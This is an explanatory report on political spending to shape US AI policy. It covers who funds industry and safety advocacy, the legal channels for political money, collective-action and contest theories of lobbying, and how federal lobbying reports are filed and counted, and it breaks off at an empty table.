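# Political Spending on AI Policy and Its Effects

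## The sides, the disputes and the legal ways to spend

Political spending on AI policy is money that companies, advocacy groups and wealthy individuals spend to shape laws on artificial intelligence. In the United States, it pays for lobbyists, election advertising and grants to nonprofits, and it has grown fast. Federal lobbying on AI reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power* (2026). By mid-July 2026, AI-focused super PACs (political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) had spent $43.3 million on that year's congressional races, according to the research nonprofit OpenSecrets, cited by NPR reporters in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).

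Whether political spending affects AI policy is much harder to establish than who pays or how much. By July 2026 federal AI legislation had stalled in Congress, which suits some of the spenders very well, but so had nearly everything else in Congress. The amounts are also uncertain. Both totals above come from reports that federal law requires lobbyists and super PACs to file, and the law requires far less disclosure from the nonprofits that carry much of the remaining money.

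### Who the spenders are

Industry means companies that build, sell or invest in AI, their trade associations, and their executives and investors when they spend on policy. Safety advocacy means groups whose main aim is to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, such as its use in making biological weapons or a loss of human control over it. Civil society means the other non-business groups active on AI policy: consumer, civil-rights, labor, child-safety, creators' and environmental organizations.

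This report classifies spenders by what they are and, for nonprofits, by their main aim. A spender's position on a bill does not affect its label. The source of a nonprofit's money does not affect it either, unless a company controls the nonprofit or uses it to run the company's own campaign, in which case the nonprofit counts as industry. When one organization gives money to another, both get a label, but the money is counted only once.

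Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, strains this rule. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, and in July Anthropic (2026) announced $20 million more. The company argued that the policies it was paying to promote do not serve its interests as a developer, because they bring more scrutiny to companies like itself and because transparency rules should spare smaller firms. A skeptic can reply that the same list of policies includes tighter export controls on chips and action against distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and these would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Molly White, an independent researcher and critic of the tech industry, told NPR that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". (NPR discloses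 that Anthropic is one of its financial supporters.)

Nobody outside Anthropic can settle its motives, and the sorting rule does not depend on them. It treats Anthropic's gifts as industry money but counts them in the safety column, because the recipient, Public First Action, is a safety advocacy group. Strategists from both parties founded and lead the group, which had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, before Anthropic's second gift, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Sorting by payer instead would move Anthropic's $40 million, nearly as much as the AI super PACs had spent on congressional races by July, into the industry column. Leading the Future, the main super PAC on the other side, would count as industry either way, since its chief funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president,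 Greg Brockman.

A nonprofit can also be closer to industry than it looks. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media (2026), a child-safety group, merged two competing California ballot measures into one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Months earlier, OpenAI lobbyists had opposed a similar bill that Common Sense Media co-sponsored, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition then sought endorsements from child-safety organizations. Several of them did not know that OpenAI was paying for the coalition, which IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* describes as entirely company-funded. People who had worked with it were blindsided, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. Under the rule the coalition counts as industry, because its sole funder had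 co-written or at least co-sponsored the measure it was campaigning for. Common Sense Media still counts as civil society, even though it backed the same measure.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit attached to OpenAI, shares all but one of its board members with the company, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. This report therefore counts its policy grants as industry spending, though a reader who gives more weight to its charitable purpose could reasonably object.

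### What they are fighting over

The sides disagree about preemption, which is whether Congress should override state AI laws with a single federal standard. This dispute affects all the others. Leading the Future wants a national approach, and one of its affiliates warned in an advertisement of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Anthropic and Public First Action oppose preemption unless Congress first enacts stronger safeguards.

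Much of the state law that preemption would override is safety regulation for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, for instance, requires developers to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Anthropic now wants rules that go beyond disclosure, including one that would let governments slow or block the release of a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe.

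Federal export controls limit the sale of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. They reduce sales for chipmakers such as Nvidia, but supporters think they protect an American lead. Fights over data centers are mostly local and concern electricity bills, water, land and noise. In May 2026, opponents of one project demonstrated at the Utah state capitol.

On child safety, the spenders disagree more about who writes the rules on chatbots for minors and whether families can sue than about whether to regulate. In March, EPIC (2026), a privacy-rights nonprofit, and other groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the California measure, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit lawsuits. On copyright, authors, artists and publishers want developers to get permission or pay before training models on their work, while many developers say the law already allows this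 training.

### Six ways to spend ten million dollars

American law treats money differently depending on the route it takes. The contribution limits below are those for the 2025–2026 federal elections.

| Channel | Who may pay | Limit | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Anyone, including companies | None | Client, rounded quarterly total, issues, lobbyists' names |
| Gifts to candidates | Individuals and traditional PACs, not companies | $3,500 per election from an individual | Names of donors above $200 |
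| Super PAC | US individuals, companies and unions | None | Donors' names, but not always the original source |
| 501(c)(4) group | Anyone, including companies | None on gifts or lobbying; election work may not be the main activity | Spending totals, usually no donors |
| 501(c)(3) charity | Anyone, with a tax deduction | None on gifts; limited lobbying; no campaigning | Lobbying totals; donors only for private foundations |
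| Think-tank grant | Anyone, including foundations | None | Foundations' lists of grants; otherwise whatever the parties choose to publish |

Suppose that an investor in AI companies has $10 million and wants a federal preemption law.

She can hire lobbyists. Each lobbying firm must then file a quarterly report that names her as the client, gives its income from her to the nearest $10,000, and lists the issues, the lobbyists, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. The whole $10 million would be visible and would stand out, since OpenAI reported $1.02 million for the first quarter of 2026. But each report would give one total for all her issues, so if her lobbyists also worked on a tax bill, nobody could tell how much went to preemption. Advertising is easier to hide. If her company ran the campaign with its own lobbyists and spent $6 million of the money on airtime urging citizens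 to call Congress, it could leave out those media fees under the usual reporting method, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). If she donated to an association that lobbies but did not help direct the work, her name would not appear.

Even a wealthy donor can give relatively little money directly to candidates. Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025) explains that the primary and the general election count separately, so one person can give a candidate $7,000 over the cycle. She can do this in every race because the Supreme Court struck down the overall cap on one person's gifts in 2014. Backing one candidate for each of the roughly 470 House and Senate seats on the ballot would cost about $3.3 million, and she would have to spend anything beyond that another way. Campaigns must itemize anyone who gives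 more than $200, according to the summary of the statute in PolicyRisk's *Title 52 Voting and Elections*, so the public can look up these gifts. A company cannot give candidates its own money, but a PAC that collects voluntary donations from its employees can give a candidate up to $5,000 per election.

A super PAC could accept the full $10 million, which has been possible only since 2010. Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation, wanted to offer a documentary attacking Hillary Clinton through cable video-on-demand just before the 2008 primaries, but federal law prohibited corporations from paying for such broadcasts close to an election. In January 2010 the Supreme Court struck down that prohibition, along with the ban on corporate independent expenditures, meaning spending that openly supports or opposes a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. According to a case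 summary by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, the Court reasoned that government may not restrict political speech because of the speaker's wealth or corporate identity. Only preventing corruption might justify a limit, and the Court held that independent expenditures "do not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption". The Court left in place the ban on corporate gifts to candidates and upheld the disclosure rules.

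Two months later, a federal appeals court extended the logic in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. The judges reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can a contribution to a group that only spends independently, so they struck down the $5,000 cap on such contributions. According to the FEC's account of the case, these groups still had to register and report. Super PACs followed within months. The Supreme Court went further in June 2026, when it struck down limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the justices recognized only quid pro quo corruption, a contribution in exchange for an official act, as a reason to limit campaign money.

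That definition leaves out the influence that people who follow AI money talk about most. White told NPR that a major purpose of the AI super PACs is "sending a message to other candidates," because whoever wins can use the victory as a threat. A legislator who drops a bill after watching a colleague face millions of dollars in hostile advertisements has made no deal with anyone. Whether legislators actually behave this way is an empirical question that the legal doctrine does not settle.

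The super PAC's public filings would list the investor as the donor of the $10 million. If the money came through another organization, they would list that organization instead. Super PACs must report their donors but not necessarily the original source of the funds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*.

The usual intermediary is a 501(c)(4) group, named after the section of the tax code for "social welfare" organizations. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) allows such a group to lobby as its main activity and to do some election work, as long as election work is not its main activity. The tax code sets no exact percentage. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025) explains that the group reports the size of each large gift to the IRS but, under rules in force since 2020, not who gave it. The public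 can therefore see that the group received the money, but only after a delay. A group that keeps calendar-year accounts and receives $10 million in February 2026 can, with an extension, file its return in November 2027, a year after the midterm elections. If the group then passed $4 million to a super PAC, the super PAC's filings would name the group but not the donor. Political writers call such funds dark money. These groups do have to name some donors to the FEC when they buy election advertisements themselves, mainly people who gave for that purpose. A court ruling has changed the details, which the FEC covers in its *Independent expenditure reporting guidance for persons other than political committees*.

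Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) group, and the public knows about Anthropic's two gifts to it, totaling $40 million, because Anthropic chose to announce them. Anthropic barred the group from spending either gift to influence the election of any candidate. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) describes the group's ties to two super PACs, one for each party. The restriction keeps Anthropic's money out of campaigns, but it may free other donors' unrestricted money for campaign spending, and outsiders cannot check how much.

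If the investor used a 501(c)(3) charity, she would gain a tax deduction but lose most ways to spend on politics. Charities may not campaign for or against candidates, and they may lobby only a little, under either of two tests. The first vaguely requires that lobbying be "no substantial part" of what they do. Chung notes that fewer than 2 percent of eligible charities had chosen the second, a sliding scale set out in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. Under that scale, a charity that spent her $10 million in one year could put 20 percent of the first $500,000 into lobbying, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest. The total would be $650,000, of which only $162,500 could go to appeals urging the public to contact legislators. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25 percent tax on the excess, and if it keeps overspending it can lose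 its tax exemption. The public version of the charity's tax return would show its lobbying total but not her name. If she set up a private foundation instead, her name would be public, and the foundation would generally owe a 20 percent tax on anything it spent on lobbying.

These limits are looser than they sound, because tax law defines lobbying as an attempt to influence legislation. Persuading an agency to rewrite a regulation does not count, so a charity can press the Commerce Department on chip export rules without using up its allowance. Charities can also set up a sister 501(c)(4) group to lobby with separate, non-deductible donations, an option the Supreme Court cited when it upheld the limits in 1983.

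The investor's last option is to pay a think tank, which is usually itself a charity, $10 million for research on why a patchwork of state laws harms innovation. Nonpartisan analysis generally does not count as lobbying, and Treasury rules let the think tank argue for a position in it if it presents the facts fully enough for readers to judge for themselves. Her grant would not appear in any lobbying report or FEC filing. A private foundation making the same grant would have to list the recipient and amount in its annual return, which is why the public record of foundation money for AI policy is much fuller than the record of gifts from companies and individuals.

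## Why some interests organize and others do not

The law opens most of these channels to anyone, so an investor in AI companies and a parent worried about chatbots have much the same right to spend money on politics. Only a few of the people with a stake in a law use that right. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest often will not organize to pursue it, even when they would all gain and all agree on the goal. Political scientists had assumed they would. Olson's explanation rests on incentives, so it applies even to people who are well informed and care about the outcome.

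### A campaign that nobody pays for

Olson starts with the idea of a collective good, a benefit that nobody can feasibly keep from the rest of a group once one member has it. A federal preemption law would be such a good for AI developers because it would free all of them from state rules, including those that never hired a lobbyist.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law is worth $200 million to each of five AI firms and that a campaign to pass it costs $30 million. In Olson's analysis, a member of a group will pay for the whole campaign if its own gain exceeds the whole cost. Any one of these firms would come out $170 million ahead even if it paid for the campaign alone. Olson also expresses this condition in shares, so that the member's share of the group's total gain must be larger than the cost divided by that gain. Here each firm's share is 20 percent, and the campaign costs 3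 percent of the $1 billion total.

Now suppose that the same law would cost 100 million people $20 each. Together they have $2 billion at stake, twice as much as the firms, and a $30 million campaign against the law would cost only 1.5 percent of that. But nobody will spend $30 million to save $20. Someone who cares only about the money has no reason to give even $5, because the campaign will win or lose without it, and if it wins, people who gave nothing save $20 too.

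Olson argued that a sensible person will still not contribute after realizing that the campaign will fail if everyone reasons this way. He compared this person to a firm in a crowded market, which knows that the price will fall if every firm produces more but produces more anyway because its own output is too small to move the price. He also pointed out that states have to tax because no major modern state has managed to live on voluntary contributions, despite the patriotism it can call on.

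Olson calls a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain even after paying the full cost alone, and "latent" if it is so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes. In an "intermediate" group, no member would pay the full cost alone but everybody would notice if one stopped paying, and the result depends on bargaining.

Even a privileged group spends less than would be best for it as a whole. A firm that gets 20 percent of the benefit stops spending when its last dollar brings it only a dollar, even though that dollar brings the industry $5. The member with the most at stake also pays more than its share, because once it has bought as much as it wants, the smaller members already have the benefit for free. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

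Olson pointed to American trade associations as evidence that small groups organize readily. In the metal products industry, 153 of 421 associations had fewer than 20 members. At the National Association of Manufacturers, which claimed to speak for manufacturing in general, about 5 percent of the members paid about half the budget. Olson thought the advantage of small groups explained why single industries kept winning tariffs and tax loopholes while business as a whole, a large and latent group, could not stop the growth of social welfare laws and progressive taxes. By the same reasoning, the few companies that build frontier models would organize more readily than the many that merely use AI.

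Large groups do sometimes organize, and Olson argued that they do it by offering something extra to people who pay or by punishing those who do not. He called these rewards and punishments selective incentives. Labor unions often made membership a condition of the job. The American Medical Association helped its members fight malpractice suits and published a journal that 89 percent of the doctors in one Michigan survey received. It could then fund its lobbying with money that doctors had paid for other reasons.

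The history of the American Farm Bureau Federation comes close to a natural test of whether people join a group for its direct help or its lobbying. Government-paid farm advisers at first gave its members preferential help, and in 1921 it had 466,000 members. Officials then restricted what the advisers could do for the organization. By 1933 membership had dropped to 163,000, although the Farm Bureau had been helping to pass laws that farmers liked. Farm incomes were also poor in those years, so the restrictions probably do not explain the whole decline.

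Olson (2008) wrote in the encyclopedia entry *collective action* that selective incentives come more easily to people who are already well placed. Skilled professionals usually organized before unskilled workers did. Unemployed people have no workplace to picket and no jobs they could restrict to members. Workers who lost their jobs to AI would have the same problem.

Olson conceded that his theory was "not at all sufficient" for philanthropic lobbies, whose supporters are mainly concerned about somebody else. Much of safety advocacy is like this. In a footnote that comes closer to this case, his 1965 book argues that if people expect a nearly infinite benefit, such as a utopia, even a minute share could be worth paying for. A donor who believes that a law would lower the risk of human extinction might reason the same way. But Olson doubted that this was the best way to explain such movements,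 and he saw a danger in stretching the theory to cover them. If every gift counts as self-interested because the giver enjoyed giving it, no evidence could prove the theory wrong.

### Wilson's four kinds of politics

A law that benefits one group usually imposes costs on another, so it helps to consider both. In the late 1970s, the political scientist James Q. Wilson sent students to study regulatory agencies, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*. He wanted to test economic theories of regulation that he thought were misguided, chiefly "capture" theory, which holds that agencies end up serving the industries they regulate. In the last chapter of the resulting 1980 book, he sorted policies by whether their benefits and costs each fall on a few parties or on many. The older examples below come from *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a Stanford teaching page.

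| Who gains | Who pays | Wilson's name for it | Older example | AI dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few | Many | Client politics | River and harbor projects | Preemption of state AI laws; tax breaks for data centers |
| Many | A few | Entrepreneurial politics | Closing loopholes | Safety rules for frontier models; chatbot rules for minors |
| A few | A few | Interest-group politics | Telecommunications | Copyright and training data |
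| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Welfare increases | Public money for AI education |

Olson's theory fits client politics best. The few who gain have strong reason to lobby, the many who bear the costs hardly notice them, and the policy passes with little opposition. The theory fits entrepreneurial politics poorly, because it implies that laws that impose costs on a few to benefit many should almost never pass. Yet Congress passed clean-air and car-safety laws in the 1960s and 1970s over the objections of large industries. Wilson credited policy entrepreneurs, such as activists, journalists and ambitious legislators, who use a scandal or a disaster to draw public attention to a harm spread across many people. His account explains how such laws can pass but is little help in predicting when they will.

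Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, stresses that Wilson was classifying changes in policy. A bill that creates safety rules for frontier models therefore falls under entrepreneurial politics, while a bill that cancels the same rules falls under client politics, even though the companies and the public are the same in both. On Wilson's account, supporters of safety rules need a crisis or a gifted organizer to pass them, while opponents can hope to undo them quietly.

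Some AI disputes don't fit neatly into a single category. A data center gives a few companies a large benefit, burdens a few neighbors with noise and water use, and may add a little to electricity bills across a whole state. The fight looks like interest-group politics before a county board and more like client politics before a state utility commission. Chip export controls impose costs on a few chipmakers. Their benefit is spread over everyone if it is national security, but concentrated if it is the edge that American AI developers gain over Chinese competitors.

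### What each side spends

In the arithmetic above, the campaign had a fixed price. In a real fight the price depends on what the other side spends. The economist Gordon Tullock published a model of this in 1980, and Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, sets out its basic form. Call the two sides' spending G₁ and G₂ and their stakes V₁ and V₂. Side 1's chance of winning is its share of the total spending, G₁/(G₁+G₂), and so its expected profit is

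V₁ × G₁/(G₁+G₂) − G₁.

Each side spends until one more dollar adds one dollar to its expected winnings. This happens when V₁G₂/(G₁+G₂)² = 1 for side 1 and V₂G₁/(G₁+G₂)² = 1 for side 2. Dividing one equation by the other gives G₁/G₂ = V₁/V₂, so the sides spend in proportion to their stakes. Side 1 therefore wins with probability V₁/(V₁+V₂) and spends V₁²V₂/(V₁+V₂)². Corchón notes that the probability can also represent a compromise, so 20 percent can mean either a one-in-five chance of complete victory or a law that goes a fifth of the way toward what the weaker side wanted.

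Each side in a fight over AI law is a group, though, and someone in it has to pay. Baik and Lee (2025), in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, prove a result that goes back to earlier work by Baik. When the whole group shares the prize and each extra unit of effort costs the same, only the member with the largest stake pays anything. That member spends until the last dollar brings it exactly a dollar of benefit. The same dollar would bring less than a dollar of benefit to a member with a smaller stake, so the other members pay nothing.

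The proof assumes that one member has the largest stake. With five equal firms, the same reasoning shows that they spend as much in total as a single firm with $200 million at stake would, but not how they divide that spending. The industry therefore competes as if its total stake were $200 million rather than $1 billion, and the public as if its total stake were $20 rather than $2 billion.

The table applies the formula to the invented example, starting with the public on its own and then adding help.

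| Who pays | Public side spends | Firms spend | Public side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public, each with $20 at stake | Far less than a cent | About $20 | 1 time in 10 million |
| A patron who values the public's victory at $50 million | $8 million | $32 million | 20% |
| A rival firm with $150 million at stake | $37 million | $49 million | 43% |
| The same $50 million patron, but the five firms pool their stakes | $2 million | $45 million | 5% |
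| Everyone on both sides pools their stakes | $444 million | $222 million | 67% |

Olson stressed that the first steps of any campaign are expensive, since a group needs an office and staff before it can achieve anything. But an industry without an organized opponent has little reason to spend much. It can have near-total control of an issue with a small lobbying budget, so measuring influence by spending alone will miss these cases.

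A patron, meaning a wealthy donor, foundation or company that pays an advocacy group's costs, greatly changes the result. If the patron pays $8 million for a 20 percent chance of victory, the public's expected gain is $400 million, or 20 percent of the $2 billion it has at stake. But the patron does not base the spending on that $2 billion. If the harm to the public doubled and the patron cared no more than before, the spending and the odds would stay the same. The public gets as much representation as the patron chooses to buy, on the issues the patron cares about.

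The rival firm does better than the donor only because it has more at stake. Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action could fit either description, depending on its motives, but the formula is the same either way. Baik and Lee also consider members who would lose from their own group's victory and can sabotage its efforts. If a dollar of sabotage cancels a dollar of support, such a member stays out of the fight unless its loss exceeds V₁V₂/(V₁+V₂). In the contest between the firms and the $50 million patron, that cutoff is $40 million. A small AI company that disliked its industry's bill would therefore stay out, and only a large one would spend money to fight it.

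*Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations* (Nti 1999) shows that raising the underdog's stake makes both sides spend more, as happens when the rival firm takes the patron's place. Raising the favorite's stake makes the favorite spend more and the underdog spend less, which is why the patron cuts her budget from $8 million to $2 million when the firms learn to pool. Heavy spending on both sides is therefore a sign of a close contest, and an underdog's small budget may reflect a judgment that the fight is hopeless.

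The model also helps explain why so few parties lobby. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) reviews work by Hillman and Riley in which contenders with low stakes may drop out, leaving only a few. It also discusses models in which one side's dollars have more effect than the other's. If the public already sympathizes with the patron's message, so that each of her dollars influences legislators as much as four of the firms', she has an even chance of winning with a quarter of the firms' stake.

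The formula assumes that political money works, so none of this is evidence that it does. In Tullock's more general version, a side's impact is its spending raised to some power. A power of 1 gives the formula above. A power of one half raises the $50 million patron's chances from 20 to 33 percent, because each extra dollar adds less impact as a budget grows. With a power of 0, spending does not affect the chances. Only evidence from real laws can show which power is most accurate. Tullock was puzzled that lobbying budgets were so small compared with the sums at stake.

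Laboratory evidence suggests that people free-ride less than the model implies. In *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups*, Sheremeta (2011) had groups of three compete, each with one high-stake member and two low-stake members. When the members' efforts were added together, all of them spent significantly more than theory predicts, including those predicted to spend nothing. When only the best effort in the group counted, the low-stake members mostly relied on the high-stake one. But everyone matters in a group of three, and the experiment cannot show how 100 million strangers would behave.

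### When large groups win

Olson's claim that larger groups do worse depends on how quickly the cost of effort rises. In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001), Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray studied contests in which each extra unit of effort costs a member more than the last. They found that if costs rise at least as fast as the square of effort, larger groups are more effective, even when members must divide the prize. If costs rise more slowly, larger groups still do better as long as enough of the prize is a benefit every member enjoys in full.

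In the invented example, the result reverses if every person and every firm has the same cost curve, with costs rising as the square of effort. The public then wins 59 percent of the time, because a hundred million people each do a tiny amount at almost no cost. The public's costs total about $2.40, against roughly $24 million for the firms. But this result requires each person to respond to an incentive worth a few millionths of a cent, and it is hard to believe that anyone does.

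Each of the two theories may be right about a different kind of political effort. Olson acknowledged that voting or signing a petition takes so little effort that people do it without weighing whether it is worthwhile, and he suggested that theories of group power might be correct if politics consisted only of voting. Money is different because every dollar donated, including the first, costs the donor a dollar. Large groups should therefore be strongest in votes, phone calls and turnout at public meetings, and weakest in lobbying budgets and super PACs. A record of spending alone will understate their political strength.

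Other scholars have explained how groups can form where Olson would expect none. Robert Salisbury, in *An Exchange Theory of Interest Groups* (1969), described the organizer as a kind of entrepreneur who invests in setting up a group and offers members benefits in return for their dues. These benefits may include cheap insurance, company or the satisfaction of standing up for a cause. Jack Walker, in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983), surveyed national associations and found that most citizens' groups had started with money from outside their membership, such as from foundations, wealthy individuals, government agencies or other organizations. This work also shows why it is hard to infer public opinion from the number of groups. Ten groups with the same funder may represent one person's concern, and an issue may have no group because it lacks a patron.

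In *Strength in Numbers* (2012), Gunnar Trumbull used consumer policy in Europe and the United States to argue that diffuse interests win far more often than Olson's theory allows, because policymakers accept their claims as legitimate. In his account, a company that asks for a favor looks selfish, so it needs allies who can credibly present the same policy as good for the public. Activists and officials can use that need to bargain for what they want. OpenAI's work with Common Sense Media on the California ballot measure fits this pattern. Trumbull chose cases in which diffuse interests did get represented, so his book is better evidence that this can happen than that it usually does.

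Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) argues that business has more influence when voters are not paying attention. He studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. While few voters cared, corporate managers generally got the rules they wanted. They had better lobbyists, and politicians with no reason to learn a technical subject deferred to them and let informal working groups write the rules. Once an issue became and stayed prominent, politicians risked losing votes, and the managers' advantage shrank. In terms of the contest model, prominence makes each dollar spent on the public's side more effective.

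Many people worry about chatbots and children, but few follow the technical definitions in a chip export rule. If Culpepper is right, companies should prefer to work through technical rulemaking or short provisions in large bills that Congress has to pass. Open election spending is risky for them because it can draw attention to the issue, so heavy spending may mean that they no longer expect to settle the matter quietly.

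### What the AI record can confirm or refute

These theories concern both who spends and who gets the policies they want. The evidence could support everything the theories imply about spending even if the money changed no law, because companies might be wrong about what their spending achieves.

1. A few of the largest AI companies and investors should pay most of the industry's political bills, even after allowing for their size. Broad contributions from small developers, or from the many companies that only use AI, would count against Olson.
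2. Money on the public's side should come mainly from a handful of patrons. A large organization that lives on small donations and offers its members nothing but its advocacy would be a serious exception.
3. Membership groups that take part, such as unions and professional associations, should nearly all have formed for other reasons, before AI was an issue.
4. Opponents of the large AI companies should have the most money where another company or industry gains from opposing them, as publishers do on copyright. They should have the least where the harm to each person is small and no patron cares.
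5. Spending on the two sides should rise together. If a well-funded opponent enters, AI companies should spend more, and a cut in their spending would contradict the contest model. Growth in the value of the industry would also push both sides up, so the timing has to be checked against the entry of new patrons.
6. AI companies should do better on obscure provisions than on prominent ones. If they win just as often while voters are paying close attention, Culpepper's argument does not carry over to AI.
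7. The companies should campaign in the name of some wider public and look for nonprofit allies who can speak for it. If they win as often by openly pleading their own case, Trumbull is wrong about what they need.
8. The side that spends more should get its way more often. This is the hardest prediction to test, because donors may choose fights that they already expect to win, and because a side that only wants to stop a bill can succeed in a deadlocked Congress without spending anything.

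## Federal lobbying reports

Several of these predictions depend on who pays. The fullest regular record of that is the lobbying report, which organizations file with Congress every quarter on form LD-2. Each report gives one total for all the issues it lists, so every published figure for "AI lobbying" is an analyst's estimate, and the estimates differ widely.

### Who has to file, and what they write down

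Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a person is a lobbyist for a client if she contacts federal officials on the client's behalf more than once and spends at least 20 percent of her time for that client on lobbying over three months. Contacts are calls, letters and meetings with members of Congress, their staff or senior executive-branch officials about legislation, regulations, contracts or nominations. Time spent preparing for these contacts counts toward the 20 percent.

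A lobbying firm must register a client once it earns more than $3,500 in a quarter from lobbying for that client. An organization that employs its own lobbyists must register once it spends more than $16,000 in a quarter on lobbying. These amounts took effect in January 2025 and change with inflation every four years.

A chief executive who meets six senators in one week and does no other lobbying that quarter falls well short of the 20 percent threshold, so she will not be listed as a lobbyist, though a registered company should still include the cost of her time in its total. Google found a way around this, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report*. For most of its history, the company included its senior executives' lobbying in its reports. In early 2020 it moved its in-house lobbyists into a subsidiary, Google Client Services LLC, and reasoned that the parent company no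 longer had to register because it had no lobbyists. The subsidiary still files the company's reports. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*, the investigation behind that account, cites lobbying lawyers who knew of a few other companies with lobbying subsidiaries, but of none that had used one to take executives out of its disclosures.

An employer of lobbyists reports what it spent on lobbying, and a lobbying firm reports what it earned from each client. One 2025 filing, Off Hill Strategies' *Lobbying Report*, names Google Client Services as the client. Google must include any fee it pays such a firm in its own total, so adding the firms' reports to the employer's report counts the same money twice. At least one published figure for 2026 seems to contain this error.

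In the rest of the form, filers choose broad subject areas from a list, such as taxes, trade or defense, and then describe the specific issues in their own words. The list has no entry for AI, so anyone who lobbies on it must choose another area and write "AI" in the description. Every count of AI lobbying therefore relies on searching the text of these descriptions.

Federal lobbying reports omit a good deal of influence work. Filers can usually leave out advertising, grants to think tanks, research that does not support a lobbying contact, and strategic advice from someone who makes no lobbying contacts for that client. For example, the defense company TurbineOne uses the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners for advice on AI messaging, but the firm has not registered to lobby for it, so the fees are not public, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental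 Clashes Ahead*.

The usual reporting method also leaves out state lobbying, including lobbying in the spring 2026 contest in Illinois between a liability bill that OpenAI supported and a transparency bill that Anthropic supported. Some organizations may instead use the tax code's definitions of lobbying, which include state lobbying and appeals to the public, so totals from different organizations may cover slightly different activities.

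### One Microsoft report

Microsoft paid West Front Strategies, a Washington lobbying firm, $60,000 in the last quarter of 2024. *Feeling the Elephant*, by the blogger cainhillier, quotes the firm's report at length. The report lists three lobbyists and three groups of subjects. The first group covers emerging technologies, AI, cloud computing, supply chain security, online platforms' liability for what users post, privacy, and government surveillance. The second is antitrust policy, and the third is two patent bills.

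Allowing for rounding, Microsoft paid between $55,000 and $65,000. Nearly all of that went to lobbying on AI if the three lobbyists discussed little else, but perhaps only a few hundred dollars did if one of them raised AI once at the end of a meeting on patents. The amount spent on AI could therefore be anywhere from just above zero to $65,000, and the report contains no evidence of where in that range it falls.

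The law does not require filers to list subjects in proportion to the hours spent on them, so the report does not show how much of the $60,000 went to AI. An even split among the ten subjects would give AI $6,000. An even split among the three groups, and then among the seven subjects in the first, would give it about $2,900. Both estimates assume that the firm divided its time equally. It is also unclear which work counts as AI lobbying. cainhillier thinks the antitrust and patent work almost certainly bears on AI, but searching all reports for those words would return too many unrelated ones to be useful.

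The same method works for a whole company or a whole year. The lower bound is the total spending in reports where every subject is AI, and the upper bound is the total in all reports that mention AI. The two bounds are very far apart for a company like Microsoft but nearly equal for Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell little besides AI.

### Counting people, clients and fees

Nobody can add up AI spending directly, so analysts have counted other things, such as lobbyists. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), written for Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy nonprofit that itself lobbies for AI regulation, counts 3,570 people in the House's database whose 2025 lobbying reports mention AI, autonomous vehicles or data centers. That is 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, and 168 percent more than the 1,332 it counts for 2022. The number who mentioned data centers rose from 68 to 406.

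This count includes anyone who appears in even one report that mentions AI, however little of their work concerned it, so some of the growth is probably relabeling. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech lobbying group Chamber of Progress, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* that people who had been lobbying on tech policy have probably rebranded themselves as AI lobbyists. Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge that the count also misses some lobbying, such as when a company writes "energy infrastructure" to mean data centers. It also leaves out work before bodies that the disclosure system doesn't cover. For example, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission represents the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, in the stakeholder process of PJM, which runs the wholesale electricity market for all or part of 13 states.

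Public Citizen's earlier report, *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (Cheng and Tanglis, 2024), is not directly comparable with the 2026 report. The 2024 report did not search for data centers. More importantly, its headline figure of "more than 3,400 lobbyists" for 2023 counted each lobbyist once per client, so a person with five clients counted five times. The 2026 headline figure of "more than 3,500" counts each person once. The table lists the figures side by side.

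| Measure | 2023, in the 2024 report | 2023, in the 2026 report | 2025, in the 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
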